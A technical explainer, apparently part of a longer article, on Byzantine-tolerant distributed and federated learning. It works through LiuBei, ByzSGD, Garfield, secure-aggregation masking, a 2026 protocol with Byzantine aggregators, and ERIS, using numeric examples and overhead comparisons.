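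Suppose the model's single parameter is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The correct workers send gradients of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, and each Byzantine worker sends −50. MDA examines 35 groups of four. The correct gradients lie within 0.5 of each other, while any other group spans more than 50, so the correct servers average the correct gradients and get 1.25. Their new model is 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 1.875.

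The Byzantine workers could have more influence by sending 1.5. MDA would then choose the group they form with the correct worker that also sent 1.5, because that group has no spread. The result would be at the edge of the correct range but not outside it.

The correct worker with a gradient of 1.5 predicts a model of 1.85. Suppose it is this worker's turn to use the Byzantine server, which sends 50. For simplicity, assume the worker's gradient is always 0.75 times the parameter. At 50, the gradient is 37.5, so k is 36 / 0.15 = 240. The worker rejects the model and tries the next server, which sends 1.875. This time k is about 0.63, close to its usual values, so the worker continues.

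With only one Byzantine server, a worker should need at most two downloads per step. If that server returns a false response every time, each worker encounters it in one step out of four, so the average is 1.25 downloads per step.

The distance filter would have accepted the false model in this example. With T = 333, the filter's limit just after an exchange is about 334 ordinary steps. One step for this worker is 0.15, so the filter accepts any model within about 50 of the prediction. El Mhamdi and colleagues likewise found that false models could pass one filter, but none passed both.

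The maximum of two downloads holds only if workers never reject a correct model. In a test without attacks, the workers rejected no more than 1% of correct models, although a cutoff at the 75th percentile might be expected to reject about a quarter of them. Perhaps k tends to fall as training settles, which would keep most new values below the cutoff. A mistaken rejection wastes computation as well as a download, because the worker has already computed a gradient for the model.

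LiuBei also trained successfully when one of its four servers was Byzantine. El Mhamdi and colleagues tried four attacks, in which the server multiplied its model by a negative number, set a random 10% of the weights to zero, sent random weights, or multiplied every weight by 1.035. The final accuracy was the same as without an attack. However, none of these attacks was tailored to LiuBei's two filters. An attacker who knew a worker's previous gradients could look for a harmful model that passes both.

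### What the LiuBei percentages measure

El Mhamdi and colleagues report that LiuBei loses about 5% in accuracy and has about 24% convergence overhead compared with ordinary training in TensorFlow. They measured both in runs without attacks, in which 20 workers and four servers trained a small neural network to sort colour photographs into ten categories.

El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the 5% loss in the model's final accuracy to the robust rule for combining gradients. An operator who ran MDA on one trusted server would probably lose about as much accuracy, so the loss comes from tolerating Byzantine workers, not Byzantine servers.

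The 24% measures time and includes the effects of both the robust rule and the extra servers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues define the same measure more precisely for ByzSGD, as the time needed to reach a given accuracy relative to TensorFlow. TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer, or roughly 354 seconds.

The ByzSGD paper also reports an overhead in throughput, the number of updates per second, of 24% to 176% with limited delays and 28% to 220% with unpredictable ones, depending on the size of the model. These figures must describe extra time per update, since throughput can't fall by more than 100%. At 220%, each update takes more than three times as long as in ordinary training. LiuBei's figure of 24% therefore describes a fairly favourable case.

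Accuracy can fall much further when workers attack. In one test, eight of the 20 workers subtly changed every part of their gradients, and accuracy was around 40%, compared with 67% without an attack. The correct workers' gradients were too noisy to satisfy MDA's condition. Larger batches of training examples reduced the noise and made training more robust. Adding servers would not have helped, because every correct server applies the same rule to the same gradients.

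### Garfield and the cost of Byzantine servers

*Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) compares the overhead of different kinds of protection. Its library works with TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular machine-learning frameworks, but replaces some of their communication. TensorFlow normally gives all machines a shared description of the computation, which a Byzantine machine could use to run its own code on the others. Replicating the server would be pointless if one replica could take over the rest, so Garfield gives each machine a separate copy. In PyTorch, some communication functions wait forever if another machine crashes.

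The table shows how much longer an update takes than in ordinary training, without any actual attacks. The ranges cover models of different sizes.

| System | Extra time on CPUs | Extra time on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted server, Byzantine workers | 69–492% | 5–219% |
| Several servers that may crash | 83–537% | 7–286% |
| Several servers that may be Byzantine, Byzantine workers | 88–544% | 14–292% |
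| No server, Byzantine peers | 161–1,135% | 24–429% |

(The paper's text labels the last row as a single-server system, apparently by mistake.)

In the introduction, Guerraoui and colleagues put the throughput overhead of tolerating Byzantine servers at 53%, compared with tolerating only Byzantine workers. The results section gives lower figures for related measurements. In one experiment on CPUs, protecting against Byzantine servers required 42% more communication than protecting against Byzantine workers alone. In another, allowing for one faulty server added an overhead of 33%.

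The table also suggests a lower overhead than 53%. At the top of the CPU range, an update with several servers takes 6.44 times as long as one in ordinary training, and an update with a single server takes 5.92 times as long, a difference of 9%. The same calculation for GPUs gives 23%. These comparisons are rough because the highest values may come from different models. Still, 53% probably describes one particular configuration and is not a suitable general estimate.

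The GPU tests used only three servers, one of which could be Byzantine, while LiuBei would require four and ByzSGD five. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that three can be enough if machines combine the models from all servers at every step. A system with five servers would send more messages, so its overhead would probably be higher than the figures in the GPU column.

Communication caused more than 75% of the overhead, and robust aggregation less than 11%. In a breakdown for one model, computing the gradients took about 1.6 seconds per step in every system, and most of the difference between systems came from the network. Tolerating Byzantine servers added at most 42% overhead on CPUs and 22% on GPUs compared with tolerating crashed servers, because most of the overhead was communication and both kinds of system send every gradient to several servers.

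Byzantine protection appears to add little overhead in that comparison partly because the crash-tolerant system already has high overhead. All of its servers process every update, and workers switch to the next server if the current one stops responding. An operator worried only about crashes can save checkpoints instead, as Google does, and send each update once. The extra 22% or 42% is relevant mainly to an operator who already keeps several live replicas.

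Guerraoui and colleagues also found that Byzantine protection lowered final accuracy by up to 10% on a larger model, while crash protection did not. In a short test, one of 11 workers and one of three servers sent false data, either random vectors or reversed vectors multiplied by 100. Ordinary training and the crash-tolerant system both failed to learn, but the Byzantine-tolerant system reached a normal, high accuracy.

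### Clients with different data

The proofs for LiuBei and ByzSGD assume that the workers' data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which is rarely true in federated learning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave non-i.i.d. data as an open question. MDA, like Krum, can exclude an honest client with unusual data. In LiuBei, such a client may also mistake a correct server for a Byzantine one.

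In the seven-worker example, suppose a hospital replaces the correct worker whose gradient is 1.0. The current model already fits the hospital's patients well, so the hospital's gradient is only 0.05, and it predicts a new model of 1.995. The correct servers now average 0.05, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, and send a model of about 1.899, which is about 0.096 from the hospital's prediction. If the servers exchange models every ten steps, the distance filter's limit just after an exchange is about 0.053, so the hospital would reject the model from every correct server and keep asking for another. With T = 333, the limit would be loose enough for the hospital to accept the model, but the hospital would also accept many more false ones.

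Many federated clients would lack the information the filters need. The Lipschitz filter relies on a worker's history, and a phone that takes part in one round and returns weeks later has almost none. LiuBei also waits for replies from every machine at each step, but federated systems are designed on the assumption that many clients will drop out. In both algorithms, workers send a gradient after each training step. Federated clients usually take many steps before sending an update, and the proofs don't cover this case.

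Each client also has to upload its update to every server. With a 90 MB model and four servers, each client uploads 360 MB per round. The EPFL experiments ran on machines with 10-gigabit-per-second connections, and communication was still the main source of overhead. Phones and rural clinics have much slower connections. MDA also requires individual gradients, so replication reduces privacy as much as it would with Krum, unless the system adds a form of secure aggregation that works with several servers.

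Garfield, a later system, comes closer to federated conditions with an option for non-i.i.d. data in its peer-to-peer mode. With this option, machines exchange and recombine their gradients several times before updating their models. This brings the correct machines closer to agreement, but it doesn't help them distinguish an unusual client from a dishonest one.

In *Fed-MS*, Qi, Ma and colleagues study Byzantine servers in federated learning itself. They focus on edge networks, where the servers are close to the clients and often outdoors, and argue that such servers are inherently unreliable. Edge networks are well suited to using several servers because they already have them and different organisations may own them.

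Surveys still pay more attention to clients than to servers. In 2022, Bouhata and colleagues emphasised Byzantine failures of worker machines. *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks* (2025) attributes Byzantine failures to malicious or compromised clients sending incorrect updates, even though it is about the same kind of network as *Fed-MS*.

### Replicas that fail together

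All of these designs tolerate only a limited number of Byzantine servers. Suppose each of LiuBei's four servers has an independent 5% chance of becoming Byzantine during training. The chance that at least two do, which is more than LiuBei tolerates, is about 1.4%, well below the 5% risk with one server. With five servers, as ByzSGD requires, the chance rises to 2.3%, because one more machine could become Byzantine and the system still tolerates only one.

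As with redundant aggregators, these figures hold only if the servers fail independently. If one company runs all the servers, replication mainly protects against faults that affect one machine, such as a damaged memory chip that silently changes the model.

A group of hospitals could get more protection if four or five of them each ran a server on site. No single hospital could then replace the model, and a break-in at one would not affect the others. But if they all ran the same version of Garfield, a bug in its median function could still give every server the same wrong result.

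## A 2026 secure aggregation protocol for aggregators that may halt or lie

LiuBei and ByzSGD replicate the server, but every replica sees every client's update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but it usually depends on a single server that has to keep running until the round ends. *Asynchronous Secure Federated Learning with Byzantine aggregators* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol meant to solve both problems. It divides the server's role among several aggregators and keeps working if fewer than a third of them stop, send false results or try to expose a client's data.

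### How masks cancel in the sum

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 1, 2 and 3, and the server should learn only the sum, 6. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number: 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 70 for B and C. One client in each pair adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +50, +20 | 71 |
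| B | 2 | −50, +70 | 22 |
| C | 3 | −20, −70 | −87 |

The three values add up to 6 because each mask is added once and subtracted once. In practice, a mask is a long list of random numbers, one for each parameter, which both clients generate from a short shared seed. The numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked number is equally likely to be anything below the limit and reveals nothing about the update. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which applies the method to recordings of brain activity, sets the limit at 2³².

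The masks don't cancel if a client disappears after agreeing on them. Without C's value, the server gets 71 + 22 = 93, which is the sum of A's and B's updates plus the 90 that C's value would have cancelled. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), clients prepare for this by splitting their secrets into shares and giving the shares to one another. If C drops out, the server collects shares from more than half of the clients, reconstructs the masks of 20 and 70, and subtracts them from 93 to get 3.

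A dishonest server could abuse this recovery step by claiming that A had dropped out while keeping A's value of 71. The other clients would help it reconstruct A's masks, and it would learn that A's update is 1. *FederBoost* (2020) describes the remedy, in which each client adds a second mask of its own and gives the others shares of that too. For any one client, the others will reveal their shares of the pairwise masks or of the second mask, but never both. If A's second mask is 9, A sends 80. A server that lies about A can remove the pairwise masks' total of 70, leaving 10, but it can't tell how much of that is the update.

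### Why a crash can waste the whole aggregation

The second mask protects clients from a curious or deceitful server, but they still need the server to compute the sum of their updates. It passes on their public keys, collects the masked updates, decides who has dropped out and gathers the shares. In an example in *LightSecAgg* (2021), one of three clients drops out, and the server has to reconstruct four masks to find the sum of the other two updates. The work of reconstructing masks grows with the square of the number of clients and takes up most of the protocol's running time, so a crash at a random moment is most likely to come after the clients have sent their updates.

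A replacement server can't simply continue from there. Suppose the first server received A's value and collected shares of A's second mask, then crashed and lost both. The replacement has no value from A, so it treats A as a dropout and requests shares of A's pairwise masks. Honest clients have to refuse, because anyone who obtained both kinds of share could read A's update, and without the pairwise masks the replacement can't finish the sum. It is safest to abandon the aggregation and start again with new masks. Clients that are still online can reuse their trained updates, but many phones may have left by then. With trusted hardware, Meta's analytics system can instead restore a partial total from an encrypted snapshot.

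Recent work on masking still relies on the server in this way. The recovery procedure in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* handles clients that drop out. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), the server recovers the exact sum before adding noise for differential privacy, so clients must also trust it to add the noise. Del Pozzo and colleagues say they know of no earlier secure aggregation protocol that allows for an aggregator halting partway through.

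### Two servers that both have to work

Some schemes avoid pairwise masks by splitting each update between two servers. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025), in *DSFL*, describe an earlier scheme, LSFL, in which a client with update w chooses random noise ε and sends w + ε to one server and w − ε to the other. If clients A, B and C have updates of 1, 2 and 3 and choose noise of 4, −7 and 5, the first server receives 5, −5 and 8, a total of 8. The second receives −3, 9 and −2, a total of 4. The first server sends its total to the second, which calculates the correct average, (8 + 4) / 6 = 2.

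Neither server can calculate this average alone. If each has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that training stops is 9.75%, almost twice the risk with one server. The second server improves privacy but makes the system less reliable. If it failed, the first server could use its own total to estimate the average as 8 / 3, or about 2.67. With thousands of clients, the noise would mostly average out and the estimate would be much closer to the true average, but the scheme as described has no such fallback.

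Herath and colleagues' DSFL scheme has the same weakness. One of its two servers selects the participants and filters out suspicious ones, while the other combines the updates and keeps the model. If either failed, training would stop unless another machine took over its job. The paper assumes that both servers follow the protocol and concentrates on privacy and Byzantine clients.

In LSFL, one dishonest client can expose every other client's update to the first server. The second server sends the first the difference between half of each client's second value and the global average. For A, this is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. If A secretly reveals to the first server that its second value was −3, the server can calculate that the average is 2. It can then use B's difference of 2.5 to find B's second value, 9, and combine it with the −5 it already has to get B's update, 2. DSFL prevents this by aggregating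 clients in groups.

### Four meanings of "Byzantine"

Several other multi-server schemes tolerate only some kinds of misbehaviour. According to Del Pozzo and colleagues, Prio replicates the server but assumes that every replica is honest. Elsa keeps honest clients' data private when one of its two servers is Byzantine, but the result may be wrong. FlexScaAgg lets clients check the result, but it halts if either of its two servers fails.

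Part of the confusion comes from the word "Byzantine", which researchers use in four ways:

| Term | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Privacy-Byzantine** | Tries to learn individual updates | A server falsely claims that A has dropped out. |
| **Integrity-Byzantine** | Tries to pass off an incorrect result | A server announces a sum of 60 instead of 6. |
| **Model-Byzantine** | Tries to sabotage the model | A client sends 976 instead of 1. |
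| **Fully Byzantine** | Does anything, including stopping | A server collects the masked updates and never replies. |

Distributed systems researchers traditionally use "Byzantine" to mean the fully Byzantine attacker, which includes the other three. A protocol that tolerates "Byzantine" servers in one of the narrower senses may not survive a power cut, so anyone choosing a protocol for its reliability should check which meaning its designers use.

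### How the aggregators remove the masks

Del Pozzo and colleagues' protocol tolerates up to $t_a$ fully Byzantine aggregators out of $n_a$, and up to $t_c$ crashed clients out of $n_c$, as long as

$$n_a > 3t_a \quad \text{and} \quad n_c > 4t_c$$

Four aggregators can therefore tolerate one Byzantine aggregator, seven can tolerate two, and a federation of 1,500 clients can lose 374. The network may delay messages for any length of time but eventually delivers them. Clients may be curious or crash, but they never send false updates.

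Each round has six steps:

1. A public function divides the clients into equal clusters and assigns each cluster to one aggregator, its coordinator.
2. Each client trains the model, limits the size of its update, and adds a mask and a little noise. It splits the mask into one share per aggregator, encrypts each share for its recipient, and sends everything to its coordinator.
3. The coordinator chooses a fixed number of clients, ρ, and forwards their shares. Every aggregator adds up the shares it receives and returns only the total.
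4. From $n_a - t_a$ of these totals, the coordinator reconstructs the sum of the masks and subtracts it from the sum of the masked updates.
5. The aggregators exchange their clusters' results. Each waits for $n_a - t_a$ results, averages them and updates its own model.
6. The other aggregators check the calculation and sign the new model. Clients train on it only if it has $n_a - t_a$ signatures.

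The fourth step works even if an aggregator has crashed. As an example without the noise, suppose two clients have updates of 1 and 2 and masks of 5 and 7, so they send 6 and 9. Each client hides its mask in a random curve whose value at x = 0 is the mask. The first uses 5 + 2x + x², and the second uses 7 + x + 3x². Aggregator 1 gets the curves' values at x = 1, aggregator 2 gets those at x = 2, and so on.

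| Aggregator | Share of first mask | Share of second mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 21 | 34 |
| 3 | 20 | 37 | 57 |
| 4 | 29 | 59 | 88 |

The totals lie on the curve 12 + 3x + 4x², and any three points are enough to find it. If aggregator 2 crashes, the coordinator can calculate 2 × 19 − 2 × 57 + 88 = 12, the sum of the two masks. It subtracts 12 from 6 + 9 and gets 3, the sum of the updates. The clients don't have to help, so they can disconnect once they have sent their data. If the coordinator crashes, the round loses the coordinator's cluster, and the other aggregators continue.

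The requirement for three totals also protects privacy. A Byzantine coordinator might ask the others to unmask two groups of clients that differ by only one member, then subtract one total from the other to find that member's update. Each request needs three of the four aggregators, so both requests would need the help of at least one honest aggregator, as in state machine replication, and it would refuse the second. However, any three aggregators working together could unmask a single client, so one organisation shouldn't run three of them.

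### Small shares and heavy traffic between servers

The shares are small because the mask comes from a short secret. Client i sends

$$h_i = g_i + A s_i + e_i$$

where $g_i$ is its update, $e_i$ is the noise and $s_i$ is the secret. The public matrix A stretches the secret to the length of the update. The noise makes it very hard to work backwards from $h_i$ to $s_i$, a difficulty that cryptographers call Learning With Errors. In the experiments, the secret had between 410 and 710 numbers, while the larger of the two models had about 550,000 parameters. With four aggregators, a client would send at most about 553,000 numbers, plus signatures and proofs. In LiuBei, it would send a full copy to each server, or 2.2 million numbers.

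The aggregators have to send far more. In the published algorithm, each coordinator forwards all its chosen clients' masked updates to the other aggregators so they can check its work, then sends every cluster's updates again when it asks for signatures. With four aggregators, 128 clients per cluster and four bytes per parameter, this is roughly 13.5 GB per round. Most of that is repeated data that an engineer could eliminate. Del Pozzo and colleagues measured computing time, not traffic, so their experiments don't show how the protocol would perform over slow connections.

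The protocol also doesn't stop a client from sending 976 instead of 1. Clients limit the size of their own updates, and the coordinator receives only masked values, so it can't run Krum on them.

### Reshuffling the clusters and including slow clients

If the clusters never changed, a crashed coordinator would exclude its clients for the rest of training, as in Tol-FL. The public function therefore reshuffles the clients each round, using the round number as its starting value. Anyone can check the result, and a Byzantine aggregator can't choose its own clients. If one of four aggregators has crashed, a client has a 25% chance of being assigned to it in any round, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of being assigned to it ten rounds in a row. Clients can also request the model from $t_a + 1$ aggregators, at least one of which must be honest.

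To include slow clients, a coordinator waits for as many clients as it can expect to reply, then chooses those it has included least often. If it accepted the first ρ updates, it would keep choosing people with fast phones and good connections. After sending its update, each client sends a short message to all the other aggregators. The aggregators share lists of these messages, so a coordinator can tell when enough clients have replied overall without setting a time limit.

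Del Pozzo and colleagues tested this rule with 1,500 clients and a single aggregator. In one test, the fast half of the clients had only images of the digits 0 to 4 and the slow half had only 5 to 9. Accuracy was about 50% without the rule and 98% with it. When the slow clients held 90% of the data, the rule cut the number of rounds needed to reach 95% accuracy from 158 to 24. When the fast clients held 90% of the data, the rule slowed training slightly, because ignoring the slow clients did little harm in that case.

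The paper claims even treatment only for the fastest $n_c - 2t_c$ clients. With 1,500 clients and the maximum number of crashes, that is 752 clients, or about half.

### Training without a common model

The aggregators never agree on a single model. Suppose the four clusters produce average gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 4. One aggregator receives the first three and averages them to get 2, while another receives the last three and gets 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, their models move 0.1 apart. Requiring agreement would prevent this but could stall training whenever the network was slow.

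The models stay close partly because any two of the four aggregators use at least two clusters in common, which makes their updates similar. Reshuffling also puts a different random group of clients in the cluster an aggregator misses each time, so no model persistently lacks the same people's data. Two models may move apart in one round and back together in the next.

The formal aim is for every honest aggregator's model to be within a set distance of the best possible model, which would also put the aggregators' models close to each other. This makes sense when there is only one best model, which the paper's problem statement assumes but which is generally not true of neural networks. The printed algorithm averages gradients, not models, so it has no step that directly closes a gap between two aggregators' models. ByzSGD does this with a periodic median. In the experiments, the difference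 between the fastest and slowest aggregators was larger when clients added more privacy noise.

### More aggregators require more noise

The amount of noise depends on how many times a client's update may count during training. Each aggregator keeps its own record of whom it has included, so adding aggregators raises this number:

$$T = \min\!\left(n_a\!\left(\frac{\tau_{\max}\,\rho}{n_c - t_c} + \Delta_{\max}\right),\ \tau_{\max}\right)$$

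Here $\tau_{\max}$ is the number of rounds and $\Delta_{\max}$ is a tolerance, usually 1. The typical size of the noise is proportional to the square root of T. The table applies the formula to 200 rounds, 1,500 clients, up to 374 client crashes and ρ = 128.

| Aggregators | Byzantine aggregators tolerated | Times one client's update may count | Noise compared with having no inclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
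| 1 | 0 | 24 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 | 95 | 69% |
| 7 | 2 | 166 | 91% |
| 10 | 3 | 200 | 100% |

Tolerating one Byzantine aggregator doubles the noise, and with ten aggregators the inclusion rule no longer reduces it. The effect on training depends on how many updates each coordinator combines. On handwritten digits with ρ = 128, the protocol reached 80% accuracy in 57 rounds when it didn't have to tolerate any Byzantine aggregators and in 66 rounds when it had to tolerate two. With ρ = 16, it took 102 rounds and nearly 300 rounds, respectively. A federation of 300 clients that had to tolerate two, with ρ = 32, didn't reach 80% within 200 rounds. The protocol therefore suits large federations better than small groups of hospitals.

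### Tests with crashed and biased aggregators

In the crash test, 1,500 clients trained models to recognise handwritten digits, and one, two or three aggregators stopped permanently after round 10. The crashes did not affect the final accuracy of the remaining aggregators. This is good evidence that training can continue without the lost aggregators, but the clients added no privacy noise, so the test leaves out the main disadvantage of having more aggregators.

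It probably didn't test mask recovery either. For the accuracy experiments, Del Pozzo and colleagues simulated message delays and then ran the training in separate scripts. They timed the cryptography on its own, using random numbers in place of real updates. An aggregator that stops between rounds is also easier to handle than one that stops after collecting its clients' updates.

Losing clients at the same time as aggregators could cause more trouble. Tolerating three crashed aggregators requires at least ten aggregators, which leaves 150 clients or fewer in each cluster. If 374 of the 1,500 clients also crashed, an average cluster would have about 113 left. The coordinators in this test each needed 128, so most of them would have to skip the round. An operator could avoid this by choosing a smaller ρ, but training would be slower.

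In another test, one Byzantine aggregator favoured fast clients, which held images from only five of the ten classes. Honest aggregators can detect this because they see which clients each coordinator includes. If the gap between how often a coordinator includes its most and least frequent clients exceeds the tolerance, the honest aggregators refuse to help it remove the masks. Without this check, accuracy fluctuated much more from round to round. The highest accuracy was about the same with or without the check, probably because the honest aggregators' results diluted the biased ones.

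This attacker was fairly easy to catch. The test doesn't show what happens when a Byzantine aggregator stays just within the tolerance, sends false totals, or replies to only some aggregators. The protocol has defences against false totals and contradictory requests, but the paper supports them with reasoning, not an experiment.

### ERIS and the loss of part of an update

*ERIS* divides the model among aggregators, which are themselves clients. This keeps a crash from stopping training and limits what each aggregator can see, without masks. The aggregators' slices don't overlap and together cover the whole model, so when everything works, the result is exactly what a central server would calculate.

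The privacy protection is weaker than masking provides because each aggregator can read its slice. In one experiment, ten aggregators trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and an attacker tried to tell which texts were in the training data. The attacker was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% when a central server received whole updates and 50% for random guessing. The model performed the same with ten aggregators as with a central server.

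A broken connection also does less damage in ERIS than in ordinary federated learning. A client that can't reach the server in ordinary federated learning loses its whole update for that round, but in ERIS a broken link loses only one slice of it. Accuracy stayed close to normal until about half of the links between clients and aggregators were failing, and it also stayed close to normal with up to 70% of the aggregators missing. Training took longer in both tests because missing contributions make each update smaller. In the printed formula, each aggregator divides by the total number of clients, so if half of the contributions are missing, the average step is half as long. Dividing by the number of contributions that arrived would probably recover much of the lost speed.

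Replacing an aggregator after a lasting crash can weaken privacy. *ERIS* recommends keeping the same aggregators and slices throughout training, because an aggregator that received different slices over time would see more of each client's data. If the clients gave the lost slice to an aggregator that already handled one, that aggregator would see twice as much of every update.

ERIS assumes that aggregators are curious but follow the protocol. A Byzantine aggregator could return any values for its slice, and clients would have no signatures to check them against. With ten aggregators, it would control a tenth of the parameters, which could easily be enough to ruin a neural network. Clients could hide their individual values by running secure aggregation within each slice. If an aggregator then crashed partway through, the work on its slice would be wasted, but the others could still finish.
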